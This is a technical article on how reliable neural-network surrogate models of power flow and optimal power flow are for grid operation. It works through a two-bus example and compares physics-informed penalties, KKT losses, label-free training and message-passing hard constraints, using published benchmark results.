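# Reliability of learned surrogate models for power-grid operation when data are scarce

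## What a surrogate model replaces in grid operation

In power-system engineering, a surrogate model is a trained model that imitates a slower physics-based calculation of how an electricity grid behaves. Most surrogates imitate power flow, the calculation of voltages and line flows from demand and generator settings. Grid operators repeat this calculation many thousands of times a day, mainly to check what would happen if a line or generator failed. Researchers build surrogates because a neural network can approximate the answer faster than a conventional solver. But a neural network returns an answer even when it is inaccurate, whereas a conventional solver reports failure if it can't satisfy the power-flow equations to high precision.

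### Buses, lines and the power-flow equations

Engineers represent a grid as a graph. The nodes are buses, the points in substations where generators, loads and lines meet, and the edges are the lines and transformers between them. In an alternating-current (AC) grid, the voltage at a bus is a wave with a magnitude V and an angle θ, which gives the wave's timing relative to a reference bus. Power also has two parts. Active power P does useful work, such as turning a motor. Reactive power Q oscillates between source and load without doing work, but it takes up capacity on the lines and strongly affects voltage.

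Grid calculations normally use the per-unit system, which divides every quantity by a fixed base value. On a 400-kilovolt network, a voltage of 0.95 per unit is 380 kilovolts. With a power base of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a load of 0.6 per unit is 60 megawatts.

Each bus has four quantities: P, Q, V and θ. The type of bus determines which two are inputs to the calculation and which two are unknown.

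| Bus type | Inputs | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Load bus (PQ) | P, Q | V, θ |
| Generator bus (PV) | P, V | Q, θ |
| Slack bus | V, θ | P, Q |

The slack bus is a single generator bus that makes up the difference between total generation and total demand plus losses. It is needed because the losses aren't known until the calculation is finished.

Two equations hold at every bus i. In the form that Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PF∆*, a benchmark dataset for power-flow models, use, they amount to:

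Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

The left side is the net power that generators and loads inject at bus i, so a pure load counts as negative. The right side is the power that leaves through the lines. The sum runs over all buses j, including i itself, and θᵢⱼ is the angle difference θᵢ − θⱼ. G and B are the real and imaginary parts of the admittance matrix, which describes how easily current passes between each pair of buses. The entry for two different buses is zero if no line connects them, so the matrix encodes the grid's topology as well as the lines' electrical properties. The equations are nonlinear because they multiply voltages together and include sines and cosines of the angle differences.

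### A two-bus example

The smallest useful grid has a source at voltage 1.0, a load that draws active power P and no reactive power (unity power factor), and one lossless line between them with a reactance of 0.5 per unit. Reactance is the part of a line's opposition to alternating current that produces no heat. Its inverse, here 2, serves as B between the two buses.

Let V be the voltage at the load and d the angle by which it lags the source. The two equations at the load bus become:

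P = 2V sin(d)

0 = 2V² − 2V cos(d)

Apart from the useless case V = 0, the reactive equation gives V = cos(d). Substituting this into the active equation gives P = 2 cos(d) sin(d) = sin(2d).

For P = 0.6, sin(2d) = 0.6 gives d = 18.4 degrees and V = 0.949. The same equations have a second solution, d = 71.6 degrees and V = 0.316, which no operator would want. Because a sine never exceeds 1, no solution exists for any load above P = 1.0. At that limit, the two solutions merge at d = 45 degrees and V = 0.707. *A Theory of Solvability for Lossless Power Flow Equations* (Simpson-Porco, 2017) treats the general two-bus case. With these numbers, its formula reduces to V² = ½(1 ± √(1 − P²)), which gives the same two voltages and the same limit.

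Engineers use the term "voltage collapse" for the disappearance of the solution. It is a property of the grid rather than the method of calculation, because the line cannot deliver more than 1.0 to this load at any voltage.

### Newton-Raphson and the DC approximation

Real grids have thousands of buses and no formula for the answer, so solvers start from a guess and correct it repeatedly. The standard method is Newton-Raphson, which often begins with a "flat start", where every voltage is 1.0 and every angle is zero. It computes the residual, which is the power imbalance at each bus under the current guess, and the Jacobian, a matrix of how fast each imbalance changes with each unknown. It then solves a set of linear equations for the correction that would remove the imbalance if the grid were linear, applies that correction, and repeats. In the two-bus example with P = 0.6, the first correction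 leaves V at 1.0 and moves d to 0.300 radians. The second gives V = 0.952, and the third gives V = 0.9487, which is correct to four decimals.

The method has trouble near the limit. The equations for the correction have a unique answer only while the Jacobian is invertible, and in the two-bus example its determinant at the solution is proportional to cos(d) cos(2d), which reaches zero at exactly 45 degrees. *Recent Advances in Computational Methods for the Power Flow Equations* (2015) explains that in large grids, too, power-flow solutions disappear where the Jacobian becomes singular. So when a solver fails to converge, the grid may have no solution, or the starting guess may just have been poor. From a flat start, the Newton-Raphson solver that Rivera and colleagues tested converged on 95.2% of their cases for a 57-bus grid but only 43.4% for a 500-bus grid. Those test sets deliberately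 included cases close to collapse, and a control room can start from a recent solution, so failures are less common in everyday operation than in these tests.

The older way to save time is the DC approximation, which despite its name describes an AC grid. It sets every voltage magnitude to 1.0, neglects losses and reactive power, and replaces the sine of each small angle difference with the angle itself. The flow on a line is then the angle difference divided by the reactance, so the whole problem becomes a single set of linear equations. Rahman and Kekatos (2026), in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, point out that this leaves out voltage magnitudes, losses, and limits on apparent power (active and reactive power combined). In the two-bus example, the DC answer for P = 0.6 is d = 0.3 radians, or 17.2 degrees, which is close, but the assumed voltage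 of 1.0 is wrong by 5%. For P = 1.2 the DC answer is 0.6 radians, which does not show that the real grid has no solution there. A surrogate is therefore worth having only if it is much more accurate than the DC approximation, which is extremely fast, and faster than Newton-Raphson, which is exact but slow.

### Optimal power flow and N-1 security

Power flow takes the generator settings as given, whereas optimal power flow searches for the cheapest settings that respect all network limits. *Synergizing Machine Learning with ACOPF*, a review by Zhao and Barati (2024), traces the problem to Carpentier in 1962. It minimises the generators' total cost subject to the power-flow equations at every bus, upper and lower limits on each generator's active and reactive output, a permitted range for each voltage and, in most versions, a maximum flow on each line. The power-flow equations are nonlinear,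 which makes the problem non-convex, so a solver can stop at a dispatch that is cheaper than any nearby one but not the cheapest overall. Market operators in the United States, who set their dispatch about every five minutes, use the linear DC version instead. Approximate methods of this kind can cost billions of dollars, according to a 2012 estimate by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cited in the review.

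Security analysis requires the most repeated calculation. A grid is N-1 secure if it can lose any single component and still stay within its limits. If the line in the two-bus example consists of two parallel lines, each with a reactance of 1.0, their combined reactance is 0.5. When one fails, the reactance doubles and the largest load the grid can serve drops from 1.0 to 0.5. The power flow equations then have no solution for the load of 0.6, which looked safe at a voltage of 0.949 with both lines in service. The intact state gives no sign of this problem, so finding it requires repeating the calculation with one line removed.

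For a grid with L lines, N-1 analysis of the lines alone takes L + 1 power flows, one for the intact grid and one for each outage. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how North American control rooms assess possible outages. Reliability standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, but most utilities run one every five minutes. The list of outages covers lines, transformers and generators above a certain size, plus credible double outages, such as two lines on the same towers. For a large region such as the western United States, one run can cover more than 9,000 cases.

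Adding processors also speeds this up, almost in proportion to their number, because the cases are independent of each other. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory solved one million N-2 cases (two components out) for the western grid within half a minute on 10,240 processor cores, according to its *Achievements*. But 9,000 components form about 40 million pairs, and a planner may want to test each pair against many patterns of demand. Surrogates are easier to justify for searches of that size than for the ordinary five-minute run, which control rooms already complete with conventional solvers.

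### Training a neural network on solved cases

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026) gives the standard form for power flow. The input x is a list of known quantities, two per bus. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, so the first layer outputs σ(Wx + b). The last layer omits σ and outputs the predicted voltages.

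To train such a network, engineers first generate many operating points and solve each with a conventional solver, using the solutions as labels. A loss function, typically the mean squared difference between predictions and labels, measures the network's error, and an optimisation routine adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) uses a training set of 30,000 simulated scenarios for a local distribution grid, with varying levels of electric-vehicle charging, heat-pump use, other demand and solar output. One of its networks has a single hidden layer of 20 units. The network that Rahman and Kekatos trained for a 6,717-bus model of the Texas grid is much larger, with two hidden layers of 6,717 units each. It has two inputs and two outputs per bus, which gives it roughly 225 million weights. Engineers can also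 train a network without labels by using the residual of the power-flow equations as the loss.

Engineers keep some solved cases out of training, using a validation set to choose between versions of the model and a test set to estimate its error on new cases. That estimate holds only for cases that resemble the test set. If the training and test loads in the two-bus example all lie between 0 and 0.8, the voltage falls gently over that range, from 1.0 to 0.894, and even a small network will fit it well. Between 0.8 and 1.0 the voltage falls by a further 0.187, more and more steeply, and above 1.0 there is no solution. The test set has no loads above 0.8, so even an excellent score does not show how the model behaves there. Outages can cause the same problem. If every training case had both parallel lines in service, and the inputs do not include the state of the lines, the network will return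 about 0.949 for a load of 0.6 whether or not a line has failed.

A power-flow problem can have several solutions, and the label is whichever one the solver reached. Rivera and colleagues therefore score models by the power imbalance their answers leave, rather than by distance from the stored solution.

A plain neural network takes its inputs as one long list, with the topology included, if at all, as extra numbers. A graph neural network uses the grid's own connections to structure the calculation. Each bus starts with its known quantities. In each round of calculation, called message passing, the network combines a bus's numbers with those of its direct neighbours and the properties of the connecting lines, using the same weights everywhere. After five rounds, the values at a bus depend on everything up to five lines away. When a line fails, it is removed from the graph and the calculation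 runs on what remains. Because the weights belong to no particular bus, the same model can also run on a grid of another size, though not necessarily accurately. Distant buses affect each other, so large grids need many rounds, but with many rounds the values at different buses tend to become too similar, a problem known as oversmoothing.

### Computing a state, proposing a dispatch, simulating motion

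Surrogate models do quite different jobs in grid operation. A power-flow surrogate computes the grid's state by taking demand and generator settings and returning the voltages, from which the line flows can be calculated. This problem has a definite physical answer, and the result can be checked with little computation by substituting the voltages into the power-flow equations.

A dispatch surrogate replaces optimal power flow and returns generator settings. These settings are a proposed action, which can be too expensive, physically impossible, or possible but in breach of a limit. A surrogate that only predicts grid conditions can also be used in dispatch. In *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate*, the neural network predicts voltages, and a conventional optimiser uses those predictions as constraints while it searches for the dispatch.

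A dynamic surrogate simulates motion after a disturbance, such as the swinging of generator rotors in the seconds after a fault. Power flow does not calculate this motion. Anderson and colleagues note that N-1 analysis solves only for the state after the outage and assumes that the grid reaches it stably, which may be false after the loss of a large generator or a key line. Control rooms make far less use of tools that simulate the transition, because these need accurate dynamic models and often high-performance computers. A dynamic surrogate has to predict a trajectory, and an error at one moment can carry into the next.

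### Average error, feasibility and the worst case

Papers on surrogates usually lead with an average error, such as the typical difference between predicted and true voltage. An operator also needs to know the largest error and whether the surrogate's answer is feasible, meaning that it satisfies the power-flow equations and every operating limit. A good result on one of these three measures does not imply a good result on the others.

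The limits alone mean that a surrogate can be accurate and still get feasibility wrong. If the lowest permitted voltage is 0.95, the two-bus grid at P = 0.6 falls just below it, at 0.949. A surrogate that predicts 0.951 is accurate to about 0.2% but wrong about whether the voltage is allowed, which is what the operator needs to know. Zhao and Barati describe a dispatch study on a 30-bus grid in which the best of four models predicted power and voltage with high precision, yet about 60% of its predictions broke a constraint.

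Small errors in predicted voltages can produce large errors in line flows, because the flow on a line depends on the difference between the voltages at its ends, divided by a reactance that may be very small. For two buses joined by a line of reactance 0.01 per unit, if one predicted voltage is 0.005 per unit too high and the other 0.005 too low, the reactive flow between them is wrong by about 1.0 per unit, or 100 MVAr on a 100 MVA base. If both are 0.005 too high, the flow hardly changes, even though the average absolute voltage error is the same.

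Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, measured the consequences on a 2,224-bus model of the British grid. They trained four neural power-flow models on about 12,000 solved cases and compared them with a trivial baseline that predicts each bus's average voltage regardless of demand. The table shows results for the baseline and for the uncorrected output of gridfm-graphkit, the most accurate of the four models on voltage.

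| | Voltage error (root mean square, per unit) | Mean power imbalance at a bus | Largest power imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voltages | 0.023 | 12 MVA | 588 MVA |
| gridfm-graphkit | 0.009 | 9 MVA | 1,982 MVA |

The trained model predicts voltage far better than the baseline, but its mean imbalance is only slightly lower and its largest imbalance is more than three times as large. That largest imbalance is equivalent to the output of a couple of big power stations, unaccounted for at one bus. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the largest imbalance varied a good deal between runs. They come from a single grid with a fixed topology, though a realistic one. Someone who read only the first column would have chosen the model. Partly for this reason, newer benchmarks such as *LUMINA* (2026), for optimal power flow, report violations of power balance and line limits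 alongside predictive error.

Even the last column shows only the worst case the researchers tested. A proof that the error stays below some bound for every input in a given range would give a stronger guarantee, which no test set can provide.

The harm from a surrogate's error depends on how its output is used. In a planning study, an engineer may use the surrogate to screen millions of cases, then solve the few hundred that deserve attention with a conventional solver before anyone builds or buys anything. A false alarm wastes some computing time, while a missed case is more serious, though another study may catch it in the months that follow.

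Control-room operators act on the result within minutes. According to Anderson and colleagues, they have 15 minutes to resolve a violation of the limits that guard against instability and cascading outages, if necessary by cutting off customers. If a surrogate misses an overload and the outage then happens, protective relays disconnect the overloaded line, its power moves to other lines, and these may overload and trip in turn. A false alarm is also costly, because the operator may move generators away from their cheapest settings to fix a problem that does not exist. A surrogate can also remove a warning that operators now rely on. When a conventional solver fails to converge on an outage, they treat the case as a possible voltage collapse and investigate, but a neural network would return a voltage even then.

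Anderson and colleagues found that, as of August 2024, few, if any, machine-learning tools for this analysis had reached utility control rooms, although researchers had been proposing them since the 1970s. They attribute this to the grid's constantly changing topology, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data.

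## Physical laws as a penalty during training

The simplest way to bring physics into a surrogate is to add a term to the loss function penalising predictions that break the power-flow equations. The network's inputs, layers and outputs stay the same. This soft constraint discourages violations but does not rule them out. Researchers call the result a physics-informed neural network, and hope it will give more physically consistent answers and need fewer solved cases for training.

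### The combined loss and one training step

Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025), in *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, give the general form. Leaving aside a term that keeps the network's weights small, it is:

L = L_label + λ L_phys

L_label measures the difference between predicted and correct voltages. For a grid with N buses, the physics term is the mean squared residual:

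L_phys = (1/N) Σᵢ (ΔPᵢ² + ΔQᵢ²)

ΔPᵢ and ΔQᵢ are the active and reactive power imbalances at bus i under the predicted voltages. The penalty weight λ sets how much an imbalance counts relative to a voltage error.

Some of these residuals are zero whatever the network predicts, because the slack bus's power and the generator buses' reactive power are outputs of the calculation and take whatever values satisfy the power balance (Stiasny and Cremer, 2026, *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers*). The prediction error then ends up in those generator outputs, where the penalty can't detect it.

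Suppose that, in one training step on the two-bus grid, the network predicts V = 0.960 and d = 0.300 radians for a load of 0.6. The correct answer is V = 0.949 and d = 0.322 radians. The predicted values would deliver 2 × 0.960 × sin(0.300) = 0.567, which is 0.033 short of the load, and leave a reactive imbalance of 0.009. The training routine then computes the gradient, meaning how the loss would change with a small change in each output, and traces it back through the layers to the weights. Both terms of the loss would fall if the angle rose. The label term would also fall if V came down towards 0.949, but the physics term would fall slightly if V rose, because a higher voltage would deliver more of the missing power. This conflict ends once the angle has risen by about 0.001 radians, after which lowering the voltage would reduce both terms. The routine adds the label gradient to λ times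 the physics gradient, changes every weight a little and moves on to the next batch.

Computing the physics term requires the load and the predicted voltages but not the correct voltages, so it can be evaluated at any load, including ones that no solver has solved. These unlabelled training inputs are called collocation points. Computing a residual only requires substituting numbers into the equations, which takes much less computation than the full Newton-Raphson solution needed for a label. An engineer could therefore solve 1,000 cases and add 10,000 unlabelled ones with little extra computation, in the hope that training will need fewer solved cases.

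The unlabelled points must still cover the conditions in which the network will be used, and some of these points may have no solution. At a load of 1.1 in the two-bus grid, no voltage brings the residual to zero, so the penalty pushes the network towards the voltage with the smallest residual. Screening out such points with a conventional solver would use up part of the computation saved by not labelling them.

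The penalty also applies only during training. Afterward, the network runs as fast as one trained without it, but nothing checks whether a particular answer obeys the equations.

### Penalties for dispatch

A dispatch surrogate needs more than a penalty on physical violations, because many dispatches satisfy power balance and only one may be cheapest. Suppose demand is 100 MW, one generator can supply up to 80 MW at a cost of 10 per megawatt-hour, and a second costs 30 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest dispatch takes 80 MW from the first generator and 20 MW from the second. Taking 70 MW and 30 MW also satisfies power balance and both generators' limits, so the penalty would be zero, but this dispatch costs 200 more per hour.

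The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that an optimum must satisfy, can detect this. Each limit has a dual variable, which is the saving from relaxing that limit by one unit. Here an extra megawatt of cheap capacity would save 20. One condition is that each dual variable times the unused room under its limit must be zero. The optimum meets this condition, but the proposal of 70 and 30 leaves 10 megawatts of cheap capacity unused, so the product is 20 × 10 = 200. Predicting a dual variable of zero would satisfy this condition but break another, which requires the generators' costs to be equal after adjusting for the dual variables.

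Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, built these conditions into a loss. One set of layers predicts the generators' output and a separate set predicts the dual variables. The loss is a weighted sum of the label error in the outputs, the label error in the dual variables and the KKT residuals. They solved 20% of 100,000 random demand patterns for training and testing and used another 50% as collocation points. The table compares the resulting network with a standard one. The worst case is the largest violation possible anywhere in the input range, which they calculated by optimisation.

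| Grid | Average breach of generator limits (MW): standard | With KKT penalty | Worst-case breach (MW): standard | With KKT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 2.58 | 0.92 | 365 | 133 |
| 118 buses | 0.66 | 3.01 | 572 | 209 |
| 162 buses | 8.65 | 5.34 | 1,725 | 696 |

The worst case improved by about 60% on every grid, but the average got worse on one. This is partly because the weights were chosen to minimize the worst-case breach, and performance reportedly depends heavily on them. The optimality conditions also contributed less than the table suggests, since an exponential penalty on the generator limits alone reduced the worst case by about as much, to 144, 177 and 672 MW. The full KKT penalty did better on line overloads. Training took almost three times as long as for the standard network.

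In DC optimal power flow, any dispatch that satisfies the KKT conditions is optimal. The AC problem is non-convex, so a surrogate can satisfy the conditions perfectly with a dispatch that is not the cheapest. The AC version of the surrogate also has to predict more quantities and balance more loss terms. In *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of dispatch surrogates, it has separate branches for generation, voltages and dual variables, each with its own weight in the loss.

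### Multipliers that adjust during training

A training routine can adjust the penalty weights as it goes instead of fixing them in advance. In *Predicting AC Optimal Power Flows*, Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019) give each type of constraint its own weight, called a multiplier. The routine trains the network for a while, measures how much its predictions still violate each constraint, and raises the multipliers accordingly. If the network already satisfies a constraint, its multiplier does not increase.

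The training penalty counts only violations, as |h| for an equation h = 0 and max(0, g) for a limit g ≤ 0. This prevents slack in one limit from offsetting a violation of another, as it can in a classical Lagrangian, and it worked better in the experiments. Average errors were as low as 0.2%, but the multipliers don't account for all of that accuracy, because the network also received the solution of a similar case as an input. The method still needs labels, because its penalty for breaking Ohm's law compares predicted line flows with the correct ones and so can be evaluated only at solved cases. The predictions still violated some constraints, so a further calculation was used to find the nearest feasible dispatch.

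### Training without any labels

With L_label set to zero, the network learns from the equations alone. *Physics-Constrained Neural Dynamics* (Liu, 2025) does this for power flow by minimising half the sum of squared residuals, which is zero exactly when the equations hold.

For dispatch, the loss must also include cost, and a fixed penalty then gives a biased answer. Suppose a generator costs 30 per megawatt-hour and the loss includes a squared penalty of weight 10 on any shortfall s, in megawatts. Producing one megawatt less saves 30 and adds about 20s to the penalty, so the loss is lowest at s = 1.5, and the trained network would leave 1.5 MW of demand unserved. Raising the weight to 100 cuts the shortfall to 0.15 MW, but no fixed weight eliminates it. An adaptive multiplier on the shortfall itself removes the bias because it keeps rising until it reaches 30, the cost of the last megawatt,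 when a shortfall no longer lowers the loss. Liu (2025), in *Neural Network Optimal Power Flow via Energy Gradient Flow and Unified Dynamics*, uses a multiplier of this kind and interprets it as a shadow price. Other label-free methods first reduce the number of variables to predict. In *Unsupervised Deep Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow via Lagrangian Duality* (2022), the network predicts only some of the variables, and a power-flow calculation supplies the rest.

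Training on the physical equations alone, without labels, gives widely varying results. Okoyomon and colleagues tried it on ten low- and medium-voltage distribution grids. After nearly six hours of training, the voltage error was 1.04 per unit, about the same as if the model had predicted zero volts at every bus. Their result shows that an ordinary optimisation routine may not reach the right answer from the equations alone. The approach does not always fail, as they also list three earlier studies that did train power-flow networks without labels.

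### A smart-grid surrogate trained on physics alone

Label-free training worked much better in *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Cestero Portu, Delle Femine and colleagues, 2025). The surrogate imitates ANM6-Easy, a simulator of a six-bus distribution grid with controllable generators and a battery. It predicts the next state (voltages, generator output, and the battery's charge and power) from the current state and a control action. The network has separate modules for voltages, generators and storage. Its loss combines power balance, the power-flow equations and the limits of each device. Each training step evaluates this loss at new points from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over a range.

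The study compares this network with three models that learn from labelled data: linear regression, random forest (an average over many decision trees) and XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones). In an interpolation test, the models trained on the whole range of states and were scored on eight subsets of it. The physics-only network had an average mean squared error of 0.32, compared with 1.39 for XGBoost, 37.1 for random forest and 55.3 for linear regression. But XGBoost had a slightly higher R² (the share of variation a model explains), at 0.9989 compared with 0.9985. For a single quantity on the same data, the model with the higher R² must have the lower squared error. The rankings probably differ here because the scores are averaged over outputs with different units, so the network's fourfold advantage in squared error may come from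 a few outputs with large numerical values.

The eight subsets also cover little of the state space. In each one, every variable lies in the same eighth of its own range, so a full battery never occurs together with low generation.

A second test used two kinds of data, and the table shows the mean squared errors. "Whole range" means samples from all possible states, and "trajectories" means states that occurred while a random or expert controller ran the grid.

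| Model | Training data | Tested on whole range | Tested on trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-only network | Unlabelled points, whole range | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| XGBoost | Whole range | 0.53 | 6.46 |
| XGBoost | Trajectories | 92.9 | 0.28 |
| Random forest | Whole range | 11.6 | 52.9 |
| Random forest | Trajectories | 100.9 | 7.6 |
| Linear regression | Whole range | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Linear regression | Trajectories | 30,129 | 15.7 |

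The physics-only network is the only model that does well on both tests. Cestero Portu and colleagues conclude that it generalises beyond its training domain, but its Sobol points already covered the whole range, so neither test took it outside that domain. The fairest comparison is with the XGBoost model that also trained on the whole range. The network's error is close to that model's on the first test and far lower on the second. However, XGBoost trained on trajectories had about half the network's error on them. In a third test, which followed two simulated episodes step by step, the network's error stayed fairly steady, while XGBoost was nearly the best model in some states and poor in others.

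The paper is mostly favourable despite its title, and discusses limitations in one paragraph of its conclusions. Accuracy fell somewhat in extreme conditions, such as when the battery was nearly full or empty. The loss terms needed careful balancing, and designing the neural network required detailed knowledge of the grid, which may not be available elsewhere.

The study also doesn't compare the network with the same network trained on labels, so it can't separate the effect of the physics from that of the architecture. It claims that the network enforces physical feasibility, but its tables don't report power imbalances or limit violations. The loss used the same equations as the simulator, but nobody has equations that match a real grid exactly.

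### Setting the weight

λ is hard to choose because the two terms of the loss can differ greatly in scale. In experiments by Okoyomon and colleagues, the label term settled at around 10⁻⁵, while the mean power mismatch was around 10². With λ = 1, the labels would have almost no effect on training. The team therefore tried much smaller values of λ, both from the start of training and in a short second phase after ordinary training on labels. The table gives the voltage errors on validation data, in per unit.

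| Penalty weight λ | Penalty from the start | Penalty in a second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Physics term only | 1.0389 | 0.0075 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0144 | not tried |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0077 | 0.0058 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0049 | 0.0043 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0043 | 0.0046 |

When the penalty applied from the start, voltage accuracy improved steadily as the penalty approached zero. Those runs took more than five hours each, compared with about one hour for the two-phase version.

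These weights do not carry over directly to another grid. The study measured power on a base of 1 MVA. On the 100 MVA base common in transmission studies, the same imbalance gives a squared residual 10,000 times smaller, so λ would have to be 10,000 times larger to have the same effect.

Small voltage errors across a very short line produce large imbalances, so the loss is extremely steep in some directions and almost flat in others. This also slows convergence, because gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it barely moves along the flat ones.

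Okoyomon and colleagues compared the penalised network, with λ = 10⁻⁸ in a second phase, with an otherwise identical one over five training runs. The penalty roughly doubled training time and produced no gain in voltage accuracy distinguishable from chance, on familiar or unfamiliar grids. The power imbalance, which the penalty is meant to reduce, was only slightly lower, and that difference could also be due to chance. This is good evidence that a penalty can be useless in practice, but weaker evidence about penalties in general, because they chose the weight for voltage accuracy, and a weight that small contributes little to the loss. A larger weight might have improved power balance but made voltages less accurate. *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2025), from the French grid operator RTE and the research institute IRT SystemX, compares penalties with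 other ways of imposing the equations.

### When the equations are wrong

A penalty can be no more accurate than the grid data it uses. Suppose the records give the line in the two-bus grid a reactance of 0.50, but the true value is 0.55. At a load of 0.6, the real voltage is 0.936, while the recorded value implies 0.949. The real grid can deliver at most 0.909, not the 1.0 implied by the recorded value. At a load of 0.95, the penalty would therefore train the network to predict a voltage of 0.81, when the real voltage has collapsed. Adding more unlabelled points would only make the network fit the wrong reactance more closely.

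If the labels come from measurements, they conflict with the equations, and λ determines where the prediction falls between 0.936 and 0.949. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026), which studies differential equations rather than grids, calls the resulting limit on accuracy a "consistency barrier". The barrier vanished when the data agreed with the equations. But most grid surrogates train on simulated labels, and a simulator with the same wrong reactance would produce labels that satisfy the equations. The error would then show up only in comparisons with measurements from the real grid.

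Before training, Okoyomon and colleagues checked that the correct voltages gave almost no residual in their loss function. This check catches differences between the loss and the simulator, such as in how they model transformers, but not errors they share.

### Small residuals and large errors

Even with perfect equations, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. Write F(x) for the residuals at a state x, and let x* be the true solution, where F(x*) = 0. If a prediction misses x* by a small error e, then F(x* + e) ≈ J e, where J is the Jacobian. The error is therefore roughly the inverse Jacobian times the residual:

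e ≈ J⁻¹ F

Near the loading limit the Jacobian approaches singularity and its inverse grows without bound. In the two-bus grid, for a prediction that satisfies the reactive equation but delivers ΔP too much active power, the formula gives a voltage error of:

ΔV ≈ −ΔP sin(d) / (2 cos(2d))

At P = 0.6, a mismatch of 0.005 shifts the voltage by 0.001. At a load of 0.995, a network that returned the solution for 1.0 would have the same mismatch but would predict a voltage of 0.707 when the true value is 0.742. This error of 0.034 is about 35 times as large, yet the penalty is the same. The sensitivity formula evaluated at 0.995 gives an error of only 0.017, because the sensitivity keeps rising as the load approaches the limit. The penalty is therefore least informative close to collapse, where an operator most needs an accurate voltage.

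In *Newton's Lantern*, Bose, Hilmarsson and Suri (2026) tracked the Jacobian's smallest singular value on a 14-bus grid. The inverse of this value is the largest factor by which the error can exceed a small residual. At one moderately loaded operating point, the value was about 0.027, so the error could already be up to about 37 times the residual.

A wrong solution can also have a residual of exactly zero. A network trained without labels could converge to the two-bus grid's low-voltage solution, V = 0.316 at a load of 0.6. Labels prevent this only if they always come from the same solution. A network trained on equal numbers of low- and high-voltage solutions would minimise its squared error by predicting their average, V = 0.632 and d = 45 degrees, which delivers 0.894 instead of 0.6. *DeepOPF-AL* (2022) gives a two-bus dispatch problem in which one load has two legitimate solutions and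 existing learning methods learn neither.

The residual is more useful away from the limit. On a nine-bus grid, Stiasny and Cremer found that predictions with unusually large residuals had larger errors. To estimate the error from a residual, an engineer has to solve a set of linear equations using the Jacobian at the predicted state. This is the same work as one Newton-Raphson step, and the solution is the correction to the prediction.

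## Physical laws built into the model or imposed on its output

Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint applies to every output of the trained network. It is either built into the model's structure or imposed by a calculation after the prediction. It guarantees only the equations it includes. Including more equations brings the calculation closer to an ordinary power-flow solution and reduces the time the surrogate saves.

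### Message passing along the grid's lines

A graph neural network passes messages only between neighbouring buses, so a disconnected line never carries a message. Its predictions can still violate the power-flow equations, because the messages are learned in training and need not represent physical quantities. During operation, each prediction takes one forward pass.

The messages can also be physical quantities. In the DC approximation, the net power pᵢ at bus i equals yᵢᵢθᵢ + Σⱼ yᵢⱼθⱼ, where the sum runs over the neighbouring buses and the coefficients y come from the lines' reactances. Rearranging this gives an update for the angle at each bus:

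θᵢ ← (pᵢ − Σⱼ yᵢⱼθⱼ) / yᵢᵢ

Each round applies the update at every bus, using the neighbours' angles from the previous round. This is Jacobi iteration, a classical way to solve linear equations, and it has no weights to train. If the iteration converges, the angles satisfy the power balance at every bus, but stopping early leaves an imbalance.

### The comparison by IRT SystemX and RTE

In *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks*, researchers at IRT SystemX and RTE compared this iteration with three methods that involve learning. They used a DC model of two grids, with 14 and 36 substations. The 100,000 training samples for each grid had randomly varied busbar connections and at most one line out of service. One test set had one line out in every case, and the other had two, which never occurred in training.

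The plain network predicts the angles directly from generation, demand and topology, and the penalised network adds the power imbalance to its loss. The iteration without learning starts with every angle at zero and runs 100 rounds on the smaller grid and 350 on the larger. The fourth method, message passing with a learned start, uses a neural network to predict the starting angles and then runs roughly half as many rounds. The table gives averages over five runs. "Violation" is the mean error in the power balance at a substation, in percent.

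| Grid | Method | Angle error, one outage | Angle error, two outages | Violation, one outage | Violation, two outages | Speed relative to DC solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | Plain network | 0.01 | 0.4 | 40% | 47% | 4× |
| 14 substations | Penalised network | 0.06 | 0.6 | 35% | 42% | 4× |
| 14 substations | Learned start | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1% | 13% | 2× |
| 14 substations | Iteration without learning | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 1× |
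| 36 substations | Plain network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 8× |
| 36 substations | Penalised network | 0.7 | 0.9 | 45% | 47% | 8× |
| 36 substations | Learned start | 0.04 | 0.06 | 20% | 26% | 4× |
| 36 substations | Iteration without learning | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 1× |

On the smaller grid, the penalty cut violations only from 40% to 35% and made the angle error six times as large. The learned start had 1% violations after one outage and 13% after two. The iteration without learning had no violations in any test. Although its imbalance was negligible, its angle error on the smaller grid was more than ten times as large with two outages as with one.

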